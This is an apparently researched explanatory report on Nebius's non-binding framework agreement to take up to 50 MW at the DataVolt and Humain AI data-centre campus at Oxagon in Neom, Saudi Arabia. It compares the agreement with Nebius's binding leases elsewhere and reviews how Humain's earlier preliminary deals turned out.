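# Nebius's preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Humain's AI campus in Neom

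## The companies, the site and the basic terms

On 22 October 2026, the Saudi artificial intelligence company Humain and the Saudi data-centre developer DataVolt announced a preliminary framework agreement with Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI. Nebius would take up to 50 megawatts (MW) at a data centre under construction at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. That would be half of the site's first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the start of a phased opening. The preliminary agreement sets out the terms the parties intend to agree, and they have yet to sign a binding one, which would oblige the Saudi side to provide a stated capacity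 and Nebius to pay for it.

Neom owns the land and leases it to DataVolt, which develops and operates the site. Humain, a state-controlled company, is DataVolt's partner in the first 100 MW. Nebius is the customer and plans to install chips made by the American company Nvidia.

### What an AI data centre consists of

Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips for video games, which require the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and AI models need similar arithmetic. Training or running a large model can take thousands of GPUs working together. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, so a data center building serves mainly to supply power and remove heat.

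The industry measures AI data centres in megawatts, not floor space. The usual figure is the IT load, meaning the electrical power available to the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads. If a site draws 1.3 MW for every 1 MW that reaches the computers, an IT load of 50 MW needs a supply of 65 MW, while a supply of 50 MW leaves only about 38 MW for computers. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026), which announced that building had begun, does not specify whether the 100 MW is IT load or total supply. It is probably IT load, since developers normally quote that figure, but a contract would have to settle the point. When Nebius signed a binding agreement with the American company AIB Data Centers in September 2026, the announcement specified 50 MW of IT capacity, as dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026) reported.

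A Nebius site at Vineland, New Jersey, gives some idea of the scale of 50 MW. *Satellite Explorer*, which the research group Epoch AI uses to track data-centre construction from satellite images, lists the site at 50 MW of IT power, with Microsoft as the user. Epoch AI puts its computing power at about 57,000 "H100-equivalents" and its cost at $1.9 billion. The H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, serves as a common unit. Newer GPUs count for more than one H100 each, so the site probably has fewer physical chips. Machines bought for late 2027 should also do more work per watt than those at Vineland, so 50 MW at Oxagon should provide more computing power. Epoch AI's capacity estimate depends closely on cooling. In July 2026 the building was nearer completion and several more chillers had arrived, but Epoch AI left its estimate at 50 MW because the chillers did not seem to be running.

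A working AI data centre has four layers, and a different company can own each one. The lowest is land with a power supply. The second is the building, with its transformers, backup power and cooling plant. The third is the computing equipment, which includes GPU servers, the network that links them and the storage that holds their data. The top layer is the cloud service, the software customers use to reserve GPUs, load data and run jobs remotely.

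At Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, it is fairly clear who would supply the land and power and who would run the computers and cloud service. Oxagon leases DataVolt the land and provides infrastructure support, and the electricity will reportedly come from Neom's wind and solar plants (Data Center Dynamics, *DataVolt plans 1.5GW data center campus in Neom's Oxagon*, 2025). DataVolt and Humain are developing the building. Nebius plans to install its own Nvidia-based computers in the space it leases, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026). It would sell the cloud service that runs on them.

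Humain's role is less clear. The company has its own cloud business, and NEOM's August announcement describes its abilities across the whole range of AI technology, from infrastructure to applications. But if Nebius supplies both the computers and the software, it would have little use for most of those abilities in its half of the building, and Humain would be only co-developer and landlord there. The August announcement gives no figure for Humain's share in the building or its costs.

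Colocation means renting powered and cooled space in someone else's data centre and installing one's own computers there. Nebius already does this elsewhere. In Israel, the property company Mega Or is to build and operate two data centres, at Masmiyya and Beit Shemesh, from which Nebius will lease a combined 80 MW, according to Calcalist's *Nebius signs major Israel data center deal*. Colocation saves the tenant from having to find land and a grid connection, but a finished building can stand empty if the tenant's chips are late, and the chips can sit unused if the building is late. Nebius will be able to use the 50 MW at Oxagon only after DataVolt and Humain have powered the building and Nebius has paid for, imported and installed the machines.

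Nebius is an AI cloud provider, a company that rents out GPU computing together with the software to use it. The industry also calls such companies "neoclouds" to distinguish them from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose older and much larger clouds handle all kinds of computing. The two groups compete, but they also do business with each other. Microsoft, for example, uses the Vineland site.

The October announcement also gives Nebius the role of anchor customer, the first large customer of a new site, whose commitment helps the developer borrow. Banks expect data centre loans to be repaid from rent, so they lend more readily and at lower interest rates when a solvent tenant has signed a contract for years ahead. It is less certain how much a preliminary agreement helps, because it shows demand but does not yet secure any rent.

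### Humain

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to combine the kingdom's AI efforts in one company. Humain's business has four parts: data centres, computing infrastructure and cloud platforms, AI models (including ALLaM, an Arabic large language model), and applications for industry and government. It aims to have 3 gigawatts (GW), or 3,000 MW, of data-centre capacity by 2030. The maximum of 50 MW for Nebius would be less than 2% of that.

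Most coverage of the October agreement named PIF as Humain's owner. Ten days later, on Sunday 1 November, PIF and the state oil company Aramco announced in a joint statement that Aramco had completed its purchase of 49% of Humain through a wholly owned subsidiary (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). PIF keeps 51% and control of the company. According to the text of the statement, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco is to contribute about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 to Humain itself, for the company to spend. Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, and it expects to use Humain's infrastructure in its own industrial operations.

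The purchase gives Humain a second rich shareholder and a large domestic customer. It does not bring in private money, since the Saudi state controls both owners. In September, Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) described Humain's separate search for outside investors while the kingdom was reining in public spending, and discussed a stock-market listing in 2029. A commentator quoted there saw a problem with the timing, because Humain would be asking the public to buy shares in the middle of construction, with most of its capital spending still to come.

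Humain also expanded its order of Nvidia chips on the day of the Nebius announcement. The new plan covers 84 MW of computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The matching 50 MW figure is no reason to treat the two as one deal, since Nebius is Dutch and would install its own computers under the framework.

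### DataVolt

DataVolt is a private company in Riyadh. Vision Invest, an investment firm established by the Saudi family businesses Abunayyan Holding and Al Muhaidib Group, founded it in 2023. TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026) calls it a "developer, owner and operator" of digital infrastructure. At Oxagon, DataVolt holds the lease and will run the building once it opens.

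DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, was previously chief financial officer and then chief investment officer of ACWA Power, a power-plant developer also backed by the billionaire Mohammed Abunayyan. He helped to raise billions of dollars of debt there for projects around the world, and said in an interview for *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) that he planned to use that experience to finance DataVolt's growth. A power-plant developer typically signs a long-term contract with a buyer for the electricity and borrows against it, and a data-centre developer can do the same with a contract from an anchor customer. The similarity is limited, however, because a power plant's product hardly changes in twenty years, while a data-centre tenant replaces its machines every few years and may want a different kind of building for the next ones.

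Nanda also told Martin that DataVolt will sell all of its planned Neom capacity to customers abroad. Nebius, as a foreign AI cloud provider, fits that plan. According to a DataVolt representative cited by ServerNews, talks with Nebius had reached an advanced stage within six weeks of the start of construction.

### Nebius

Nebius is based in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq. It is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Russia's largest search engine, after that company sold its Russian businesses in 2024. The group kept a data centre in Finland, several smaller businesses and many engineers. It changed its name and put most of its effort into renting out GPUs.

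Nebius gets its capacity by leasing data centres and by building its own. It has its own data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland, and ServerNews lists sites that it leases or intends to lease in Britain, France, Iceland, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. Its construction projects are a 240 MW data centre at Béthune in northern France, another planned at Independence, Missouri, and a project of about a gigawatt in Pennsylvania.

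Oxagon would thus be one of many sites for Nebius, and small compared with the largest. Nebius is the first customer at the campus, so DataVolt and Humain have more to lose if the talks fail. Nebius could look for 50 MW elsewhere, as it did with AIB a month earlier, but the developers would have a half-built data centre and no tenant to show their lenders. That probably gives Nebius more bargaining power over price and dates, though a shortage of powered buildings elsewhere would reduce it.

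### Neom, Oxagon and the three sizes

Neom is a development region in Tabuk Province, in north-west Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced the project in 2017. PIF owns the company that runs Neom, which is the campus's landlord, and also backs Humain. A dispute over the land is therefore unlikely, but a tighter PIF budget could affect the project through both companies.

Oxagon is Neom's industrial city, in the south-west corner of the region. DataVolt's lease there is for land, although Data Center Dynamics describes Oxagon as a floating city, after the original design. Neom advertises the site to data-centre companies as having land already zoned for industry, large-scale energy, and subsea cables to Europe and Africa. The cables are essential to DataVolt's plan to export, because customers abroad must send their data to Neom and receive the results.

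DataVolt and Neom signed the agreement for the campus in February 2025, three months before PIF launched Humain. DataVolt was to invest an initial $5 billion in the first phase of a planned 1.5 GW campus, and NEOM (2025) expected that phase to be operating by 2028. Data Center Dynamics reported that phase's capacity as 300 MW. By 31 August 2026, when the companies announced the start of construction, the first phase had grown to 360 MW, and Humain had joined DataVolt to develop 100 MW of it.

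Three sizes are therefore in circulation, each inside the next, and the Nebius capacity looks very different against each of them.

| Size | What it covers | State in autumn 2026 | Share that 50 MW would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 MW | The part that Humain and DataVolt are developing together | Under construction | 50% |
| First phase, 360 MW | The first stage of DataVolt's campus, including the 100 MW | Work has begun, on the first 100 MW | About 14% |
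| Full campus, 1.5 GW | Everything DataVolt plans at Oxagon | Planned | About 3% |

Press reports do not always distinguish between the 100 MW, 360 MW and 1.5 GW figures. Arab News, for example, gave the project's total planned capacity as 360 MW, which is only the first phase, under a headline about a "giga campus", a term that fits only the 1.5 GW figure. The article also calls the campus Humain's, although NEOM's August announcement presents both the 360 MW and the 1.5 GW as DataVolt's and limits the joint development to 100 MW. The 100 MW figure is the most relevant to the Nebius agreement because it is the only part under construction. Nebius is the first customer, and half of the 100 MW still had no announced customer on 22 October.

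## What the framework says and what it leaves undecided

The October announcement came from the Saudi side, and Neom published a release titled "International Agreement Strengthens Data Center Capabilities". Nebius does not appear to have issued its own press release or stock-market filing.

Nebius's silence is weak evidence of doubt, because landlords often announce its leases. Kao Data (2026), a British data-centre operator, announced the 22 MW that Nebius is taking at Kao's Harlow campus, and Mega Or disclosed its 80 MW contract with Nebius in Israel to its investors. Nebius reports its largest sales to the US markets regulator, though, and TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement* took the possible value of the 2025 Microsoft contract from such a filing. A preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW may have been too small or too early to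 report. Still, the published terms come from the two companies that most need a tenant, and Nebius does not seem to have confirmed them publicly.

### The published terms

According to Telecompaper, the agreement outlines how the campus's data-centre capacity would be allocated. The only published terms are the 50 MW maximum, Nebius's role as anchor customer, the phased opening from the fourth quarter of 2027, and Nebius's plan to use Nvidia-based equipment.

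Arab News gave the opening date for the project as a whole, without a separate date for Nebius's space. Since Nebius would take at most half of the 100 MW, its halls could be the first to open or the last. No end date for the phasing has been published either. ServerNews wrote that Nebius would take the 50 MW "at the initial stage", which leaves room for a larger lease later, but it did not mention any right to expand.

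It is also unclear who Nebius's landlord would be. Arab News described an agreement between Nebius and Humain, while Telecompaper named both Humain and DataVolt as signatories. DataVolt is more likely to be the landlord, since it is the leaseholder and operator. But a tenant might prefer a promise from state-backed Humain to one from DataVolt, a young private company. A Nebius subsidiary signed the 80 MW contract in Israel, according to The Tech Capital's *nebius secures 80mw israel capacity in 880 million mega or build*. If a subsidiary also signs for Oxagon, DataVolt's lenders will probably want the parent company to guarantee the rent.

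None of the commercial terms is public. Colocation customers usually pay a monthly rent for each kilowatt they reserve, plus electricity, so a contract would need to set the rent and a method for pricing electricity. It would also need to set the length of the lease, and nobody outside the talks can estimate the total rent without knowing that. The companies have not disclosed any minimum capacity Nebius must take, any advance payment, any compensation if the building is late, or the conditions under which either side could end the agreement.

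Nebius and Humain have also not specified whether the 50 MW is IT load or total supply. The two figures differ at AIB's site in the south-eastern United States. The Chinese news agency 财联社's *AIB Data Centers与Nebius签署协议 将在美国东南部提供50MW AI数据中心容量* (2026) reported a 15-year agreement with the utility for 65 MW of power to support 50 MW of IT capacity.

### "Preliminary", "framework" and "up to"

If the preliminary agreement never leads to a binding one, DataVolt would normally have no claim to years of rent, and Nebius no claim to a data hall. The preliminary agreement's legal effect depends on its wording and governing law, neither of which is public. English courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to agree. New York courts sometimes hold the parties to a promise to negotiate in good faith, so a company that abandons the talks without a proper reason may have to pay damages.

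The word "framework" is less informative, because a framework agreement can be fully binding. For example, a supplier and a customer may fix prices and conditions for orders the customer places later. But Arab News referred to a "proposed framework", which suggests that the Oxagon terms were still open to change.

"Up to 50 MW" sets a maximum but no minimum, so it is consistent with a final contract for 20 MW or with no contract at all. Signed contracts also use "up to", but they usually include a firm commitment. Microsoft's contract with Nebius, for example, was worth $17.4 billion. TechRadar reported that this could rise to $19.4 billion if Microsoft bought additional services or capacity, so only about a tenth of the larger figure was optional.

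Nebius valued its agreement with Meta at "up to approximately $27 billion". Part of that sum is for capacity that Nebius intends to sell to other customers, with Meta buying whatever is left, so the final amount from Meta depends on how much Nebius sells elsewhere. No comparable commitment to buy unsold capacity is public for Oxagon.

The same phrase can also give the tenant an option, in which case the developer might hold 50 MW while Nebius decides how much it wants. Developers often charge for this because they can't lease the held space to anyone else, but the companies have not disclosed a reservation fee.

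A preliminary agreement can still contain some binding clauses. Confidentiality clauses are common, and one would explain why neither side has discussed the price. So are exclusivity clauses, in which the developer agrees not to offer the space to other tenants for a set period, perhaps a few months, so that the customer can pay engineers and lawyers without fear of losing the site. The agreement may also specify who pays those costs and when the talks lapse. An exclusivity clause at Oxagon would protect Nebius without obliging it to take the space. It could leave the developers worse off if the period ended without a contract, since they would have turned other tenants away.

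### How the press reported it

Several headlines made the agreement sound more settled than it was. Data Center Dynamics reported that Nebius was signing on for 50 MW, omitting "up to". ServerNews, which drew on that article, kept "up to" but used a Russian verb that can mean either "is leasing" or "will lease", and its text did not call the agreement preliminary. The Arab News headline described Nebius as Humain's first customer, but the photo caption used the conditional, saying Nebius "would become an anchor customer".

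The best evidence against the firmer headlines is the DataVolt representative's remark in ServerNews about reaching an advanced stage of talks within six weeks. A developer with a signed lease would have good reason to mention the lease instead. The remark can be read in two ways, and on both Nebius had not yet leased the space. The representative may have meant the talks that produced the framework, since six weeks from a start at the beginning of September runs to the middle of October, shortly before the announcement. Or the representative may have meant talks for the final contract, which would then have been well advanced by the time of the announcement.

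News about Humain has caused similar confusion before. In January 2026, TRENDS MENA reported that Humain had "secured" up to $1.2 billion from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, though the same article called the agreement non-binding. Loan agreements for just over half that amount followed in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

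### What a binding agreement adds

Nebius's firmer agreements elsewhere suggest what an Oxagon contract would have to settle. EconoTimes' *Nebius Deal Anchors AIB's AI Pivot Amid $4.8 Million Quarterly Loss* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the AIB deal, using the developer's regulatory filings. The figures for the newest of the three Mega Or contracts come from CFi.CN's *Nebius获134MW数据中心新协议 AI算力增长获保障* (2026). A dash in the table means no public figure has been found.

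| Agreement | Capacity | Length | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon (preliminary, October 2026) | Up to 50 MW, IT load or total supply not specified | – | Project to open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| AIB, South Carolina (binding, September 2026) | 50 MW of IT capacity | 12 years at first | 25 MW in the fourth quarter of 2027, 25 MW in the first quarter of 2028 |
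| Mega Or, Israel (earlier contract) | 80 MW: 22 MW at Masmiyya, 58 MW at Beit Shemesh | 5 years, with an option to extend | Masmiyya in the third quarter of 2026, Beit Shemesh in phases from then to the first quarter of 2027 |
| Mega Or, Israel (November 2026) | 134 MW of IT capacity at two sites | 7 years, with a 5-year option to extend | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Kao Data, Harlow (June 2026) | 22 MW | 10 years | – |

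All four of the firmer agreements specify a length, which varies considerably, and a capacity figure without "up to". A developer generally wants a long contract, because it can borrow more against twelve years of rent than against five. Nebius has reason to want a shorter one, since it cannot be sure what GPU computing will sell for in the 2030s. An option to extend is a compromise that favours the tenant, because Nebius can stay if the site is still useful and leave if it is not. The Tech Capital reported that the extension in the 80 MW contract would be on the same terms, which also protects Nebius from a rise in rent.

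The AIB deal shows how a contract can divide the risk of delay. AIB is converting a former Bitcoin-mining site into two 25 MW halls. EconoTimes reports, citing AIB's quarterly filing, that Nebius would receive rent credits if the halls are late, reducing its later rent to make up for the lost time. Nebius could also end the agreement under certain conditions and recover its prepayments. Without terms like these at Oxagon, Nebius would have little recourse if the building opened a year late.

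After the end of September, Nebius also placed a security deposit and a charge for fitting out the halls in escrow, where a third party holds the money until agreed conditions are met. AIB has since reported receiving a first payment. It is still arranging the rest of the financing, and Cailian Press (财联社) reported that AIB expected debt and preferred equity (shares whose holders receive dividends before ordinary shareholders) to cover most of the construction cost. AIB signed its tenant first and is using that contract to raise the money, as DataVolt may hope to do.

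Nebius's contract with AIB is binding but does not guarantee a data centre. AIB's delivery dates depend on permits, financing and construction. The company had $25.5 million in cash at the end of September, a small fraction of what 50 MW of data-centre space costs, and its quarterly revenue was $800,000. Humain has far richer owners, so the Saudi project may be more likely to get funded, although Nebius has a firmer legal claim on AIB. An Oxagon contract would probably also carry conditions, including US permission to ship the chips.

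A contract must also settle how the machines will be cooled. Kao Data announced that the Harlow deployment under its agreement will use direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat away from plates mounted on the processors. The building needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that suit the tenant's machines, and these are expensive to change once installed. DataVolt and Humain can build the shell at Oxagon without a final specification from Nebius, but they will need one, or a good guess, before they fit out the halls.

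The public may learn much less about a binding Oxagon contract than about AIB's. Most of what is known about AIB's and Mega Or's deals comes from their disclosures to shareholders, whereas DataVolt is private and Humain has not yet listed its shares. Their announcement could resemble Kao Data's, with a capacity, a contract length and a named site but nothing on rent or penalties. Even that would be a clear advance on the October terms if the companies dropped "up to" from the capacity and called the agreement binding or definitive.

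### Whose computers

Nebius could operate at Oxagon through colocation, installing its own machines in rented space, or through the partnership model it introduced in 2026, in which a partner supplies the computing capacity and Nebius supplies the software and the customers. The owner of the machines bears most of the loss if they stand idle, so the choice affects how much Nebius would risk in Neom.

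Humain would be a plausible partner, since it has a cloud business and is already buying Nvidia GPUs. Arab News also wrote that Nebius would "off-take" the capacity. The term comes from energy contracts, in which a buyer commits to take a plant's output, and here it could equally mean buying computing power or leasing space.

Most of the evidence suggests colocation, however. ServerNews reported that Nebius plans to put Nvidia-based equipment in leased space to meet growing demand for its own services. Telecompaper described the agreement as covering data-centre capacity, which in the industry normally means space with power and cooling. DataVolt's involvement is also consistent with colocation, because it develops and operates data centres. The reports do not settle who would own the servers, since a tenant can install machines owned by a finance company and pay for them in instalments.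 But they give no sign that Humain would supply the servers.

Humain's expanded Nvidia order does not change this. The plan that The National reported leaves 34 MW after the US customer's share, less than the 50 MW that Nebius might take. If the final agreement is for colocation, Nebius will need to order its own GPUs for Oxagon, whereas under a partnership Humain would more likely order them.

### Since October

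By early December 2026, no binding agreement for Oxagon had been made public. Nebius had continued to sign contracts for space elsewhere, including one with Mega Or for 134 MW, more than two and a half times the 50 MW maximum at Neom. That contract, which became public on 30 November, suggests that Nebius still wants more capacity and can commit to it quickly, though it had already done two deals with Mega Or and presumably had an earlier contract to work from.

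Six weeks is a short time to negotiate a lease that may run for a decade, so the lack of a contract is not yet a bad sign. But the target date limits how long the talks can last. AIB signed with Nebius 12 to 15 months before its first hall is due, and the new Mega Or contract came 16 to 19 months before expected completion. If Nebius signed for Oxagon at the start of 2027, it would have 9 to 12 months before the first phase is due to open. Construction at Oxagon has already begun, which partly makes up for the shorter lead time, but Nebius would still have to agree on the fit-out and get its machines in that time.

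## How Humain's earlier preliminary agreements turned out

Humain has announced most of its large projects in the same form as the Nebius agreement, with a maximum size, a target date and no public binding contract. Nine of these announcements were at least eleven months old in early December 2026. Five of the nine projects had reached construction or operation, at least in part, but none is known to be running at the size Humain first announced.

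Press reports use "deal" for very different levels of commitment, so the cases below are grouped into four stages: announced, binding, under construction and operating. An announced project may have only a framework agreement, or less, while an operating one runs jobs for customers. Companies rarely publish their contracts, so some announced projects may have become binding without the public knowing.

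### Projects that reached construction or operation

The building at Oxagon is the result of a preliminary agreement. Humain and DataVolt signed a framework in November 2025 for several gigawatts of data centres, and nine months later they broke ground on 100 MW, at most a twentieth of the planned capacity, according to Middle East AI News (2026). The framework may not be the only reason the project went ahead, since DataVolt had agreed on the campus with Neom before Humain existed. Middle East AI News expects the 100 MW to go live in 2028, while the October announcement says the site will open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both dates can be right if only a first part opens in 2027, but some of Nebius's space might then not be ready until 2028.

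The best-documented case is a building contract with Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology company that has to report large contracts to the stock exchange. Eye of Riyadh's *MIS wins project with HUMAIN worth over 155% of 2024 revenues* (2025) reported that MIS won the job of designing and building an AI data centre for Humain on 23 December 2025 and expected to sign on 15 February 2026. It signed on 5 March 2026, 72 days after the award, for about 1.88 billion riyals ($501 million), according to Ismail's *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (2026). Zawya reports that the contract lasts 12 months, so the building should be finished around March 2027.

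In August 2026 Humain enlarged that project from 50 MW to 250 MW. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) put the new value at more than 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion). The price rose almost in line with the capacity, which suggests real additional work. But the extra 200 MW is based on a letter of award, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026), and the first award took ten weeks to become a contract. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*, citing the company's filing, reported that work on the addition would start soon and that the original 50 MW remained on schedule. Another contractor, Edarat, already has a $52.7 million package to design and supervise the expansion, according to Nexithon Technologies.

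MIS is an encouraging precedent for the building at Oxagon, but a weaker one for the lease. Humain is the customer in the MIS contract, so it could approve and fund the deal alone, whereas the Oxagon lease requires a foreign company to decide to pay Humain and DataVolt.

Humain's agreement with the American chipmaker AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is the clearest example of one that led to running machines. In May 2025, the two companies agreed to invest up to $10 billion in 500 MW of computing over five years. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that a cluster of its MI355X GPUs was serving customers in Saudi Arabia, but it did not disclose the cluster's size in megawatts.

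AMD and Humain also have a joint venture with Cisco, which makes networking equipment, but it is further from completion. When the three companies announced it in November 2025, AMD (2025) described a first phase of 100 MW using the newer MI450 GPUs. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had contracted to supply that capacity to Luma AI, a video-generation start-up, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). AMD's August 2026 announcement instead describes a "next phase" of up to 250 MW, with the first capacity due in the second half of 2027. That phase will use the MI400 series, which includes the MI450, so the larger figure probably includes the original 100 MW. None of those chips are known to be running yet.

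In October 2025, Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, joined Humain in a plan for AI chips that run trained models. The target was 200 MW, "starting in 2026" according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm, though Semafor understood it as 200 MW by 2026. Some of these chips are in place. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that the software company Adobe is moving work onto them, but does not give the total power of the installed chips.

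### Projects that shrank, slipped or stalled

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Humain in May 2025. By November the plan was for up to 150,000 AI chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Amazon (2025). In August 2026 Amazon announced up to 50 MW in the zone by 2028 and did not mention the 150,000 chips. For comparison, Humain's own plan for a first 50 MW data centre had room for 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of a 2025 interview with Amin. At that ratio, 150,000 chips would need more than 400 MW, although Amazon's own chips may use less power.

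ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) describes the 50 MW as a first stage. That may be so, but the part with a date is a small fraction of what the companies announced. AWS also planned to open a general cloud region in Saudi Arabia in December 2026, but that is a separate project dating from 2024, so its opening would not count as progress on the AI Zone.

The largest single project has shown the least progress. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported Elon Musk's announcement in November 2025 that his AI company xAI would develop a 500 MW data centre with Humain. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* called it a framework agreement. In February 2026, Humain disclosed a $3 billion investment in xAI, and Fast Company Middle East's report on it repeated the 500 MW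 plan without adding a site or a date. Neither company appears to have announced a location, a binding contract or the start of construction since.

Humain's partnership with AirTrunk, a data-centre developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, looks similar from outside. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported an initial investment of about $3 billion. *Kirkland Advises Blackstone-Backed AirTrunk on Strategic Partnership with HUMAIN* (2025), from AirTrunk's lawyers Kirkland & Ellis, described an agreement "to form a strategic partnership", which suggests that much was still to be negotiated. In September 2026, Amin told Martin in an interview for *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (2026) that Blackstone had committed the $3 billion. No site or building work seems to have been made public.

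Humain has probably also missed a target of its own. By August 2025 it had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam, and Amin expected both sites to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Some of the machines now running may be there, but Humain does not appear to have announced 100 MW at either site. In October 2026 it was still seeking a builder for Al-Saad, a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) valued the contract at about $1 billion. Al-Saad may be the Riyadh site from 2025 or an additional one.

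### How often and how fast

| Project | First announced | Size announced | Position in early December 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataVolt framework | November 2025 | Several GW | Work began on 100 MW in August 2026 | Under construction |
| MIS, original building | December 2025 | 50 MW | Contract signed in March 2026, completion due around March 2027 | Binding, with work reported on schedule |
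| MIS, expansion | August 2026 | 200 MW | Letter of award | Announced |
| AMD | May 2025 | 500 MW over five years | First cluster running, size not disclosed | Partly operating |
| AMD and Cisco joint venture | November 2025 | 100 MW at first, 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 250 MW planned from the second half of 2027 | Announced |
| Qualcomm | October 2025 | 200 MW | Some chips in place, size not disclosed | Partly operating |
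| AWS | May 2025 | More than $5 billion, later up to 150,000 chips | Up to 50 MW planned by 2028 | Announced |
| xAI | November 2025 | 500 MW | No public site or contract | Announced |
| AirTrunk | October 2025 | About $3 billion | No public site | Announced |
| Riyadh and Dammam | August 2025 | Up to 100 MW each | Target date passed, full opening not confirmed | Under construction when announced |

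These projects overlap, so adding their capacities together would double-count some of the megawatts. For example, AMD's chips could go into a building that MIS is constructing.

The MIS deal is the only one with public dates for both the award and the signed contract. Two others allow a rough comparison. The DataVolt deal went from framework to construction in nine to ten months, though the binding contract may have been signed before construction began. The loan framework with the National Infrastructure Fund also took nine to ten months to lead to loans, which totaled just over half the framework's size.

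The median for the three is between nine and ten months, but that excludes agreements that still have no public binding contract. Including the ones with xAI, AirTrunk and AWS, all more than a year old, raises the median to about eleven months or more.

If the wait is nine or ten months, Nebius would sign for Oxagon in late July or August 2027. If it is eleven months, Nebius would sign in late September, just before the site is due to start opening. A data-centre lease should be quicker to negotiate than a state loan, and Nebius signs leases often. Still, Humain would have to move faster than it usually has to meet the Oxagon timetable.

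Three cases, or six, are too few for a reliable forecast, and they are not a random sample. Companies announce openings but seldom announce that a plan has lapsed, so the public record probably makes Humain look more successful than it is. But a large campus can take years to build, and thirteen months without news of xAI or AirTrunk does not mean that either plan has failed. The count also omits projects too new to judge, such as a 250 MW data centre with the American company Together AI, announced around the beginning of September 2026. Another is a 6 GW campus for which Humain chose an infrastructure contractor that month, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

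### What is running at the end of 2026

Humain has not published its operating capacity, so any total is an estimate. Amin said that the company would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, and each can draw up to 1,400 watts, according to Middle East AI News. The GPUs alone would therefore draw up to about 18 MW, or perhaps 25 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Humain also runs a cloud service on Nvidia's HGX B300 systems, the Qualcomm chips, and an older cluster built with the American chip company Groq, but the sizes of these are not public. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that deployment of the Nvidia systems in the October order will start only in the fourth quarter, so they will add little this year.

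Humain could have around 75 MW of Nvidia and AMD capacity running if the first 50 MW Nvidia data centre, which Amin planned for 2026, is complete, or half that if it is not. A range of 30 to 100 MW seems reasonable. For comparison, all data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those for ordinary computing, totalled 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures in Fortune.

Reports also differ on Humain's target for 2030. Nexithon Technologies gives it as 3 GW, and Amin spoke to Martin of building "towards 3 gigawatts" without naming a year. Fortune reported a roadmap to 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, close to what Amin had said in 2025. Even 100 MW would be about 5% of the lower 2030 figure and 3% of the higher one. To reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, Humain would have to add about 450 MW a year, nearly as much as all of Saudi Arabia had in early 2026. To reach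 3 GW, it would have to add about 725 MW a year.

### Humain's account of its speed

Amin told Martin that a year earlier Humain had been "a PowerPoint" and that people could now see the results for themselves. Some evidence supports his claim. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that within 16 months of Humain's launch, the company had put into service AMD's largest cluster for running AI models outside the United States. Humain told Bloomberg that the war between the United States and Iran had not delayed its timetable, Fortune reported.

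Some of that speed may have come from using existing buildings, since installing GPUs in a working data centre takes much less time than building one. Humain awarded MIS a 51 million riyal colocation contract in October 2025 (Argaam, *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN*, 2025) and a larger hosting contract the following June (Mubasher, *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector*). Oxagon needs a new building, so the slower projects are the better guide to its timing.

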